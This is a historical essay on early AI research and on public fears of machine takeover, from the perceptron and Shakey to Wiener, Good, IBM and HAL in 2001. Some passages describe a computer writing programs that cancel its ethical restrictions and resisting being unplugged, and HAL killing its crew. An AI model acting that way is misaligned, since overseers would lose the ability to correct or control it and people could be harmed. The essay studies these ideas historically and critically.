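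Reporters also framed the perceptron in Cold War terms. Nichols suggested that it might someday help American leaders respond to Soviet advances, and he presented a thinking machine as a weapon that the right side would own. Readers worried about the Soviet Union therefore had reason to hope that the navy's machine would work. Reporters had welcomed the translation machine in 1954 for much the same reason.

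In December The New Yorker joked about the perceptron more gently than earlier reports had. It titled its piece about Rosenblatt "Rival", which made the machine a competitor to people, and called the perceptron his brilliant offspring. Rosenblatt picked up a cream pitcher and said he recognised it as a pitcher although he had never seen it before. When the magazine asked what the perceptron could not do, he answered love, hope and despair, and asked why anyone should expect a machine to understand the human sex drive when people didn't. He also said that his colleague Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding at the Office of Naval Research, disapproved of loose talk about mechanical brains and preferred the term "self-organizing system", though Rosenblatt thought that term described exactly what a brain was.

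In the preface to his technical book *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) complained that the popular press had handled the first announcement with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He wrote that headlines like the one in Tulsa "were hardly designed to inspire scientific confidence". He also objected to newspapers giving "perceptron" a capital P, as if it were one particular machine. When people asked him how Perceptron was performing, he was tempted to reply, "Very well, thank you, and how are Neutron and Electron behaving?" He was worried about what other scientists thought of him, and did not mention public fear. He gave three reasons for the scientists' hostility: the press coverage, the lack of mathematical rigour in his early reports, and a general failure to understand that the perceptron was a model of the brain.

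The complaint is weakened by Rosenblatt's own introduction of the perceptron as a machine that responds "like the human mind". Some of his colleagues held the publicity against him. One, whom Dobson and Mosteirin quote from a later history of AI, called him "a press agent's dream".

The laboratory built a perceptron, the Mark I, which learned to sort simple shapes. Smithsonian magazine describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher teaches a perceptron to distinguish men's faces from women's. He projects slides and works two switches, one labelled "man / woman" and the other "wrong / right". The work is repetitive, and the film shows the human trainer's role much more clearly than the 1958 announcement did.

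In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book that proved limits on what simple perceptrons, an early type of neural network, could compute. Funding for neural network research then fell to almost nothing, according to a standard textbook cited by Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project. Soon after the book came out, the most frightening article on AI of the period quoted Minsky more than anyone else.

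### Shakey

Between 1966 and 1972 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed a robot called Shakey, which shook when it moved. It was a box on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and feelers that detected collisions. A large computer in another room did the calculating. The Defense Department paid for the work, and SRI had originally proposed machines for military reconnaissance.

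Shakey's programs turned the camera's picture into a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one spot, and compared neighbouring numbers. A large difference, such as between 20 and 180, probably meant that an edge lay between the two spots. The programs then fitted straight lines to the likely edges and compared the lines with the few shapes they had descriptions of, such as blocks, wedges and doorways. The researchers made this easier by furnishing Shakey's rooms with large plain objects and dark baseboards.

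A program planned the robot's route by searching through points it could reach without hitting anything. For each point, the program added the distance the robot would have travelled so far and the straight-line distance still to go. Suppose the robot could pass to the left of a box, with 3 metres travelled and 4 to go, or to the right, with 2 travelled and 6 to go. The totals are 7 and 8, so the program would explore the left side first. If the left side proved blocked or winding, its total would rise and the program would go back to the right. A straight line is never longer than the real route, so the program could safely stop once a complete route had the lowest total. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of SRI published this method, A*, in 1968, and programmers still use it.

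Another program planned the robot's actions. It had a list of things the robot could do, with the conditions each action required and the changes it would make. If the goal was to push a block off a platform, the program worked backwards from that goal. The robot had to be on the platform, and to get there it had to go up a ramp. The ramp had to be against the platform, so the plan began with pushing it there.

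Shakey was a real advance because it combined vision, planning and movement in one machine, but it worked only in rooms that the researchers had prepared for it. It understood about a hundred words of typed English and could not cope with an ordinary cluttered office. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that it "could barely negotiate straight corridors!"

Journalists could describe this kind of work calmly, as an early report in the trade magazine Electronics (May 1967) shows. It covered the robot projects at SRI and MIT, focusing mainly on the equipment and who was funding the work. It quoted Minsky's modest description of his aim, "to build a robot that can orient itself to the physical world". It also passed on a rumour that government and military agencies were having similar work done in secret, and treated this as business news, though a popular magazine could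 have made it sound sinister.

### The "first electronic person"

*Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach's article in the 20 November 1970 issue of *Life*, promised readers "the fascinating and fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own". *Life* was one of the most widely read magazines in the United States. The robot's name was Shakey, but Darrach spelled it "Shaky" throughout.

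Darrach begins comically, comparing Shakey to an ice-cream wagon in need of paint and assuring readers that it has no death-ray eyes. A scientist then types an order to push a block off a platform. Darrach follows the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour as it looks into one room after another, until it finds the platform and stops. He thinks that its wheels are too small to climb up, and gets gooseflesh when he realises that "Shaky" is "thinking the same thing I am thinking!" The robot fetches a ramp, straightens it, drives up and pushes the block off. An SRI scientist adds that if you keep moving the platform, the back of your neck prickles at being "hunted by an intelligent machine".

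Up to this point, the article describes an electronic brain on wheels. Darrach then turns to predictions by Minsky, who had helped found AI and had advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001*. According to Darrach, Minsky said "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself and reach genius level in a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach checked this with other researchers and reports that many thought the timetable wishful and suggested 15 years, but that all of them expected the machine.

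Most of the article's warnings also come from Minsky. He said that people's limited minds might not be able to control "such immense mentalities". A computer that could program computers would lead to one that could design a better computer, and so on, and he feared that "the spiral could get out of control". This idea, now usually called the intelligence explosion, came from Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Minsky said he had warned the Pentagon "again and again" that this was very dangerous, but the people there did not seem to understand.

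Between the quotations, Darrach makes an argument that goes much further than the coverage of the translator or the perceptron. He says that industry, telephones, power and government already depended on computers and would stop if someone disconnected them. He predicts that officials would also hand over economic planning, military strategy and diplomacy, because computers would be faster and cheaper. Programmers could instruct a computer to test every important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer able to write its own programs could also write one that cancelled those instructions. "There need be no question of computer malice here," Darrach writes, because the computer would simply have found a way round a restriction. If it ever rated its own efficiency above its duty to people, it could destroy society, or humanity.

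He then objects that people could unplug it. Minsky replies that switching off a system that runs a country's defence or economy is "like cutting off its food supply", and that the Russians, only about three years behind, would have the country at their mercy. People also could not rely on catching the problem early, because the largest computers were already hard to monitor. Minsky and Papert therefore thought researchers would have to solve the problem of control before anyone put computers in charge of systems essential to survival.

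If they failed, Minsky says, people might never regain control and would survive at the machines' "sufferance". His next sentence became a heading in large type: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

Darrach describes a machine takeover in the strict sense, by an indifferent machine. Butler had imagined people growing dependent on machines, and Burck's sources had worried in 1964 about officers who could not keep up with military computers. Darrach adds a machine that removes its own restrictions, though he introduces the danger with an older image, writing that some scientists fear that "the godsend may become a Golem".

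The article also includes Minsky's more hopeful prediction that computers will free people from dull work and could "rehumanize" them. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, worries that people with nothing to do might succumb to "the diseases of leisure". Darrach mentions that many computer scientists regard talk of independent computers as "cybernetic hoopla", though he dismisses most of them as engineers preoccupied with hardware. He ends the article with Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory who he had hoped would cheer him up. Quillian says that if people and machines come into conflict, his loyalty will be to intelligent life, "no matter in what medium it may arise".

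### How far to believe Life

Parts of the article are wrong. Darrach credits the theory of the universal computer to "Ronald Turing" instead of Alan Turing. He writes that Shakey, with the right equipment, could spend months on the moon without instructions from Earth and lay planks across crevices. He also writes that its creators could teach it to recognise a familiar face "merely by adding a few equations", but recognising faces reliably was still difficult in 2012, even with much better computers.

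The people who built Shakey made a more serious accusation, that Darrach had invented parts of his story. Bertram Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told the historian Pamela McCorduck in an interview quoted by Muehlhauser that the team had been "completely taken in" by Darrach's sincerity. He said they were changing computer systems during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. On this account, Darrach made up both the walk down a corridor behind the robot and the gooseflesh. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. McCorduck wrote that AI researchers felt victimised by "outright lies".

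McCorduck writes that Minsky was so angry that he wrote a long rebuttal, and Crevier writes that he "vehemently denied" the forecast of three to eight years and issued a letter denouncing the article. Neither gives the letter's text in the passages that Muehlhauser quotes, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. The closest source to a primary one is an interview with Minsky in a book published in 1997, 27 years after the article. In it he said that the forecast was "made up". He recalled that he had believed in realism, which John McCarthy had summed up as the view that, with hard work, an intelligent system might arrive in four to four hundred years.

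That recollection is also open to doubt, because Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing McCarthy's joke before 1981, or McCarthy making a similar one before 1977, by which time early optimism had embarrassed the whole field. In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is much longer than the eight years in the Life quotation and much shorter than four hundred years, so neither figure matches what he was publishing. Minsky may have said something rash in conversation, Darrach may have made a vaguer remark more specific, or Darrach may have invented the whole quotation.

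The claim that every researcher expected such a machine, often within about 15 years, also looks doubtful. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Only 27 percent expected it within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

The denials that survive in detail concern the forecast, not the remarks about losing control. None of the people Muehlhauser quotes says that Minsky specifically disowned the sentence about pets. McCorduck describes a rebuttal of "quotations attributed to him", which may have included that sentence. The argument about a computer that overrides its ethical instructions is quite unlike the usual newspaper stories about robots, and it fits with what Good had already published, so Darrach seems more likely to have heard some version of it at MIT than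 to have thought of it himself. Still, given Raphael's testimony, Darrach's article alone cannot establish what Minsky believed about control.

Readers of Life could not have known that Minsky would disown the statements attributed to him, so whether he made them matters less for understanding the public's fears. They read that a leading scientist expected a machine as intelligent as a person by 1978 at the latest, and that it might keep people as pets. The article brought the fear to a very large audience and gave it the authority of MIT, but it is not evidence of how many readers believed it.

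### Cats and ImageNet

In June 2012 researchers from Google and Stanford University described a network that had learned something close to what Rosenblatt had promised in 1958. They trained it for three days on 16,000 processors, using ten million unlabelled still images from YouTube videos. Training adjusted the network's weights so that it could reconstruct each image from a simpler internal version. The researchers later found one artificial neuron that responded strongly to cats' faces and others that responded to human faces and bodies.

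The ImageNet contest that autumn was a stricter test, because the organisers had labelled the pictures and could count mistakes. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a network on about 1.2 million photographs in a thousand categories. Like the perceptron, the network adjusted its weights in response to errors, but it had eight layers of them, and the program calculated how much each layer had contributed to a mistake. The network could make five guesses for each new picture, and all five were wrong 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the best rival system. Within a few years most researchers in image recognition were using networks of this kind.

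The press treated the cats as a comic subject. The New York Times headline was "How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000", and its reporter, John Markoff, joked that Google's artificial brain had done what millions of people do on YouTube, which is look for cats. His report expressed some wonder and contained little to frighten anyone. General newspapers gave the ImageNet result much less attention when it was announced. In November Markoff included the Toronto group's work in a front-page article on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. In that article he did mention the danger that robots might replace human workers.

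That was the fear of unemployment that Burck had described in 1964, and Markoff did not turn it into a fear of takeover in either article. By then machines could recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs. When Life wrote about people as pets, the robot it described needed specially prepared rooms to find a wooden block. The more alarming coverage came when machines could do less, so it did not simply follow their abilities.

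## What early researchers and IBM said about control

It is unclear from Darrach's article in *Life* what Marvin Minsky thought about losing control of machines. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had already written under their own names that people might lose control. Arthur Samuel of IBM had told Wiener in print that he was wrong, at about the time IBM was losing interest in AI.

### Turing's two broadcasts

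Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the universal computer, gave two BBC radio talks in 1951 about machines that might think. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reprints the climax of each. In the talk first broadcast on 15 May, Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep such machines subservient, perhaps "by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said they would still feel humbled as a species. He added that pigs or rats might in theory overtake people too, but nobody worried about that because these animals had not grown much cleverer in all the time people had lived with them. Machines might overtake people within a thousand years, a possibility he called "remote but not astronomically remote".

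Turing (1951) gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* as a talk on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studio. He assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken because they would have plenty to do trying to understand the machines. He said the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

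Turing gave reasons why machines would become cleverer than people, but not why cleverer machines would take control. For that he relied on Butler, whose machines rule because people depend on them, regardless of how clever the machines are. He also didn't sound alarmed. Gonçalves reads the talks as irony with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals who guarded their own position. One likely target was Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon who had warned in 1949 that comparing minds to machines encouraged dangerous political dogmas. On this reading, Turing hoped that machines would turn intellectual work into ordinary mechanical work and spread power more widely. Despite the irony, Gonçalves thinks Turing believed such machines were possible. Radio listeners could hear Turing's prediction more than two years before IBM's translator reached the front page of the New York Times.

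### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on the dangers of automation at a scientific meeting in Chicago, and the journal *Science* printed a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that the public was too calm about these dangers. He began by saying that the man in the street believed nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, so people can always step in and change what it does. Many people, he wrote, had therefore "pooh-poohed" the dangers and rejected Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

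His own argument began with the speed of machines. A machine can get ahead of a person without being cleverer. People may be able to work out what it did, but only long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before he can stop the car.

Wiener then turned to learning, using IBM's checkers-playing machines as his example. A simple game program scores each possible move by multiplying factors such as pieces won and freedom to move by weights and adding the results. A learning program also reviews past games and looks for the weights that best fit the games it won.

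Suppose a program gives a weight of 3 to each piece won and 1 to each extra square its pieces can reach. One move wins a piece but gives up a square, for a score of 3 − 1 = 2. A second move wins nothing but gains a square, for a score of 1, so the program takes the piece. If its past games then lead it to raise the weight for squares to 2, the scores become 1 and 2, and it makes the second move instead, though its programmer never told it to. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who had written them. He thought they showed originality and had escaped "the completely effective control" of their makers.

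Wiener then turned from checkers, where losing harms nobody, to nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that a learning machine would one day decide when to push the button. Its designers would have to train it on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win "a nominal victory on points".

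An off switch would not necessarily help, because an operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. He also cited "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a spell could stop the broom, but the boy might have drowned before finding it if he had had to search his master's books. Likewise, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

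Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" to explain how a goal can go wrong. In the story, a father acquires a talisman that grants wishes and asks it for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. The father wishes for his son back, but a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away. Wiener valued such tales because the magic in them grants wishes literally. The father gets the money he asked for, but he had not thought to specify that his son must not die for it.

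Wiener concluded that before people start a machine they cannot interfere with, they should make sure that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". The disaster he described requires a bad goal, a machine too fast for people to correct the goal in time, and damage that nobody can undo. It does not require the machine to hate anyone, so this is an early and careful account of an indifferent machine.

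Wiener did not keep strictly to that idea. He cited the monkey's paw, but also the malicious genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill whoever frees him. He also compared machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could be completely both, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners. He wrote that as machines improved, the "dominance of the machine" that Butler foresaw was coming nearer. This is the only part of the article in which machines come to rule people, and it is the weakest, because a slave has interests of his own before he has a master, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would acquire any.

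### Samuel's reply

Samuel had written IBM's checkers program, so Wiener was using Samuel's own work against Samuel's view. Samuel replied in Science that September, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints with cuts. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, and it has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what was put into a machine comes out, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

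Douglas Hartree had said much the same about ENIAC in 1946. Good (1962) recalled the claim as a cliché of computing conferences, where people said that a computer would do only what it was programmed to do, "except when it goes wrong". He added that early computers went wrong very often but did nothing intelligent even then. He accepted that the cliché had been useful for explaining the computers of the time.

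By the 1970s some researchers thought that Samuel's program had helped to refute him. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that the program had come to play like a good county player, far better than Samuel himself, and had helped discredit cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". Michie had a professional interest in saying so, but Samuel agreed that the program regularly beat him.

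Samuel and Wiener were both right about checkers. Every move the program made followed from Samuel's instructions, including the instruction to change its own weights. But Samuel could not have predicted those weights, and Wiener's warning depends only on that. Similarly, the bottle factory owner's own order produced every unwanted bottle and ruined him. By denying that machines have a will, Samuel answered the fear of a malicious machine and the comparison with slaves, but not the point about badly stated goals. If a machine's intentions are whatever its programmer specified, a mistake in the specification matters a great deal.

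In an interview for the 1964 *Fortune* article, Samuel gave Burck another argument. He expected machines to modify their own rules, program other machines, and even design and build more powerful ones. But people would first have to show them how, which would require understanding intelligence better than they did then. Samuel thought this growing understanding would keep people in control. He also said that the program that beat him at checkers used nothing a person could not know, and only did in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He meant this to be reassuring, but he was conceding Wiener's first point, because a person who needs years to check a few seconds of a machine's work cannot step in while it is running.

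Samuel admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate by others that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. Connecting each of 10 billion cells to all the others gives that total. But Burck himself gives an average of 100 connections per cell, which at the same prices would cost about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred-millionth as much.

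Samuel had ended his passage in Science by arguing that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He seems to have expected readers to find both absurd. But Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the best-known AI researchers, could accept the second option. They told Burck that people were no more and no less determinate than computers, since their genes programmed them at birth and experience did so afterward.

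Wiener's argument has weaknesses that Samuel does not mention in his surviving words. A factory owner would normally notice the bottles piling up well within six months. Engineers can also build checks that work as fast as the machine does, such as a counter that stops production when the warehouse is full. Wiener's argument was stronger for nuclear weapons, where there might be no chance to correct a first mistake, but the machine he feared did not exist in 1960. He thought automata were probably already in use there, but only ones that did not learn.

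Long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, returned to the dispute and praised a 1952 paper in which Wiener had been much calmer. Wiener then thought the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will, which is close to what Samuel later told him. Samuel regretted that Wiener had gone on to develop an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and judged his fears largely unjustified. But Samuel also explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain far simpler than brains. Samuel thought this was a mistake, and pointed to chips that would soon hold a million circuit elements. Against Wiener's later fears, Samuel cited the great deal of good that computers had done by 1981. But Wiener had been writing about machines too fast for people to correct, and few computers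 before 1981 had had the chance to do irreversible harm at that speed.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. He had used the word "explosion" for a runaway improvement in machines by 1959, when, as Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him, he expected people to hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines and stop needing to work. He gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

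1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows fairly easily from the first two, although Good's definition compares the machine only with individuals, and teams design computers. The fourth requires a further assumption about how much better each new machine would be. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more able, the 50th successor will have an ability above 11,000. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total will never pass 120. Good's four steps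 give no reason to expect the first pattern instead of the second, so "unquestionably" is too strong. They do show that an explosion is possible if someone can build the first machine.

Good thought that this would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Samuel would have agreed. He had also told *Fortune* a year earlier that machines would one day design more powerful machines, which is Good's third step. But Samuel expected human understanding to stay ahead of the machines, whereas in Good's argument people need to understand only the first one, because machines design the rest.

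Control therefore depends on that first machine. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would be asking the machine how to restrain it, and they could rely on its answer only if it was already docile. Good did not explain how to make a machine docile. Wiener's warning also applies, because even a perfectly docile machine would carry out a badly stated wish.

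Gizmodo, a technology site, points out that people who quote the passage often cut it off before the condition about docility. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good recommends building such a machine soon: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He did not say which stories he had in mind. The remark shows that he knew the idea from fiction, but not that he got it there.

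### The poll of 1972

In June 1972 ten men met for five days at a villa on Lake Como in Italy to discuss the threats that machine intelligence might pose to humanity. Michie organised the meeting and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, used its archives to challenge the idea that Joseph Weizenbaum was alone among AI researchers in worrying about such threats. John McCarthy took part, although a later history of AI claimed he had refused. The papers Michie chose for discussion included Good's article on the ultraintelligent machine and one by Weizenbaum, but not Wiener's article from Science.

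Those present worried, among other things, about political megalomaniacs using intelligent machines. They decided to wait until the technology had advanced further, saying it was too early to speculate. Powell thinks this was disingenuous, since they had gone to Italy to speculate, and that threats to their funding were part of the reason. If so, researchers in the early 1970s had a motive to play down their worries in public.

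A poll from the same year, 1972, gives some idea of how common such worries were. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence gave forecasts of human-level AI. The poll also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to Michie's summary, quoted in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered this question called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

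So roughly half of the specialists who answered did not dismiss the idea of a machine takeover, which Wiener had accused the public of laughing off. But Michie's summary does not give the number who answered, and AI Impacts could not establish whether he had run the poll himself. The question set no date, so a scientist could answer "substantial" while expecting no takeover for a century. Most respondents also expected the field's success to enrich human intellectual and cultural life rather than let it wither. The poll cannot show whether they were thinking of arguments like Good's, of stories, or of the article that *Life* had published less than two years before.

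### Why IBM cooled on AI

IBM was one of the first companies to support AI. IBM researcher Nathaniel Rochester helped write the Dartmouth proposal, and he and several colleagues attended the workshop in 1956. IBM afterwards welcomed McCarthy to its research laboratories, but its interest then faded. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American support for computing, an internal IBM report of about 1960 "took a strong position against broad support for AI", though work on checkers and chess continued. The Council's account does not give the report's reasons.

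Popular histories often say that frightened customers, or in some versions unhappy shareholders, made IBM back away. The story about customers comes at least partly from Samuel. In *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) writes that she first heard from him that Thomas J. Watson Sr., who ran IBM for four decades, had worried that loose talk about intelligent computers would scare customers away. Samuel worked for IBM at the time, so he may have known, but this is his recollection of Watson's worry, and McCorduck published it about half a century later. Her chapter on IBM does not mention shareholders.

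The dates do not fit well either. Watson died in June 1956, the month the Dartmouth workshop began, so he cannot have ordered a retreat in 1960. He might have objected to talk of electronic brains while he was alive, and his successors might have inherited the objection. But IBM's 1954 press release about the translator, issued when Watson was chairman, used the word "brain" in its first sentence.

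Ralph Gomory, IBM's head of research, disputed this story. McCorduck had criticised the company in a book, and when she met him at a party in 1983 he told her that it had no bias against AI. He conceded that until a few years earlier IBM had seen little potential in programs that reasoned with symbols, then the main approach to AI. One of his mathematicians joined them and complained that expert systems had accomplished nothing. Gomory was defending his employer, but companies commonly cut research they doubt will pay off. McCorduck later decided that he was right about how seriously IBM took the field.

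There is better evidence that the computer industry tried to change its public image. In 2000 Charles Yood, a doctoral student in history, came across boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, which describes his work, reports that the whole business-machine industry, not just IBM, ran a full-scale public relations campaign against the picture of the computer as a giant brain. The companies wanted to persuade people that computers would not destroy their jobs, and even testified before Congress. In one cartoon of the period, a boss shouts at a clerk that the company doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that.

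A government study of 20 companies in 1961 gave the industry some support. It found that large new computers had affected 2,800 employees, only nine of whom had lost their jobs. Yood considers this a little misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant.

IBM was still giving the public a similar message two decades later. McCorduck remembers full-page advertisements from about 1981 assuring readers that computers were only big dumb machines that could never think. She also heard from a legislative assistant in Washington that IBM had approved of government spending on a new generation of computers on condition that nobody called them AI machines, though that is hearsay. Samuel's reply to Wiener suited IBM's message, but he probably meant it, since he was still defending it in 1981 and was the one who told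 McCorduck about Watson's worry.

Customers may therefore have had some influence on how IBM talked about AI, and perhaps on what it paid for. Office staff at these companies feared for their jobs, and senior managers, according to Yood, disliked handing their data to the young men who ran the computers. Both were reasons to be wary of buying a computer, but neither was about machines taking over.

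## How films showed machines turning on people

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, a computer that runs a spaceship, kills four of its five astronauts. I. J. Good, whose argument for an intelligence explosion had just been published, and Marvin Minsky of MIT advised Kubrick on the film. IBM lent Kubrick equipment and expertise. His memos and the advisers' recollections survive, so historians can trace some of HAL to laboratory research.

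### What the advisers contributed

In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, an interview recorded in 2011, Minsky recalls that Kubrick first consulted him about computer graphics. Kubrick hoped to use them for much of the film, but decided artists could do better and hired them to draw the ship's flickering displays by hand. He was also curious about AI and invited Minsky to the studio in England, where he mainly wanted to know whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky answered that their voices would be very good, but he doubted they would understand very well what they were saying. HAL understands everything the astronauts say, so Kubrick either ignored this or decided it would spoil the story. Minsky added that his forecast had come true, which is a reason to treat his 45-year-old memory with some caution.

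Kubrick would not tell Minsky the plot of *2001*. In the interview segment *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, Minsky says he knew only that the film would have an intelligent machine in it. But he heard enough about the action to draw mechanical hands for the ship's small repair pods on the back of an envelope, and in another segment, *I created part of 2001*, he says that Kubrick built exactly those hands. Minsky did not know that HAL would use one of the pods to kill an astronaut.

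Good's contribution is less clear. Virginia Tech, where he taught from 1967, says HAL "presumably owed much" to him, but this is a guess. Kubrick did use Good's term, telling an interviewer, Kohler, that the only real question about the film's science was "the concept of the ultra-intelligent machine", and that he had found a general consensus on it among computer experts. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick and published a novel of the same story, also used Good's and Minsky's names to explain how HAL thinks, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. In the novel, the two men discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically, much as a brain develops. Rosenblatt's perceptron had helped to prompt Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, so Clarke's HAL is indirectly linked to the navy's machine of 1958. HAL never designs a better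 computer in the novel or the film, although that idea made Good's paper famous.

IBM's part in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is the best documented. In *What was HAL?*, Abrams (2017) uses Kubrick's archive to show that the company gave technical advice, supplied equipment such as a typewriter terminal, and produced a design for the ship's computer, then called Athena. Kubrick wanted something simpler, with devices that actors could use in action scenes. In a September 1965 memo, reprinted in BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*, he asked his colleague Roger Caras to get him "a mad computer expert" from IBM to help with dialogue.

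Eleven months later, after he had finished shooting the actors, Kubrick asked Caras whether IBM knew that one of the film's main themes was "a psychotic computer", because he did not want the company to feel swindled. Caras rang IBM's director of public relations and explained that HAL causes human deaths. He reported that IBM had no objection as long as nobody linked its name to the equipment failure. Abrams also writes that IBM insisted that its logos be removed from the ship's instrument panels and advised its employees not to see the film. The computer industry had spent years telling customers that its products were not giant brains, yet in 1966 IBM was willing to help with a film about a computer that kills people.

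Many viewers have noticed that each letter of HAL comes just before the corresponding letter of IBM. Kubrick and Clarke both denied that this was intentional. Abrams doubts them and cites another critic's estimate that the odds against a coincidence were 8,788 to 1. That figure is right only if every string of three letters was equally likely, but a talking character needs a name that people can say. If the writers were choosing from a hundred short men's names, the odds would fall to about 100 to 1, which is still suspicious but much less so.

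### Which of HAL's abilities existed

HAL's last song has the clearest origin in a laboratory. As the astronaut Dave Bowman disconnects its memory, HAL sings "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly. John Kelly and Carol Lochbaum of Bell Labs had already programmed an IBM computer to sing it, with an accompaniment by Max Mathews. History of Information's *The IBM 7090 is The First Computer to Sing* dates the recording to 1961, while Guinness World Records' *First song performed using computer speech synthesis* gives 1960 and a different IBM model. Clarke heard a demonstration while visiting his friend John Pierce at Bell Labs.

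Kelly and Lochbaum's program treated the throat and mouth as a row of short tubes of different widths. Where two tubes meet, part of the sound wave continues and part reflects back. The reflected share is the difference between the tubes' cross-sectional areas divided by their sum. If a tube of 3 square centimetres leads into one of 1, the share is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or half. Moving the tongue changes the widths and therefore the reflections, turning an "ah" into an "ee". The program did the same by changing numbers. A computer could therefore sing in 1968, though not nearly as well as Douglas Rain, the actor who voiced HAL.

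The film's prediction that a computer could beat a casual chess player was also modest. HAL beats the astronaut Frank Poole in a match that, according to Abrams, copies a 1910 game, with HAL playing the moves of the winner, Willi Schlage. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack entered tournaments against people and won some games against amateurs. Good was working on a five-year plan for chess programs at about the same time.

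In *2001*, HAL learns of the astronauts' plan by reading their lips through a window, without hearing them. The first automatic lip-reading system appeared 16 years after the film, according to *Audiovisual automatic speech recognition*, and was less ambitious. Petajan (1984), in *Automatic Lipreading to Enhance Speech Recognition (Speech Reading)*, proposed adding pictures of the mouth to a recording of the voice, because programs that used sound alone made too many mistakes.

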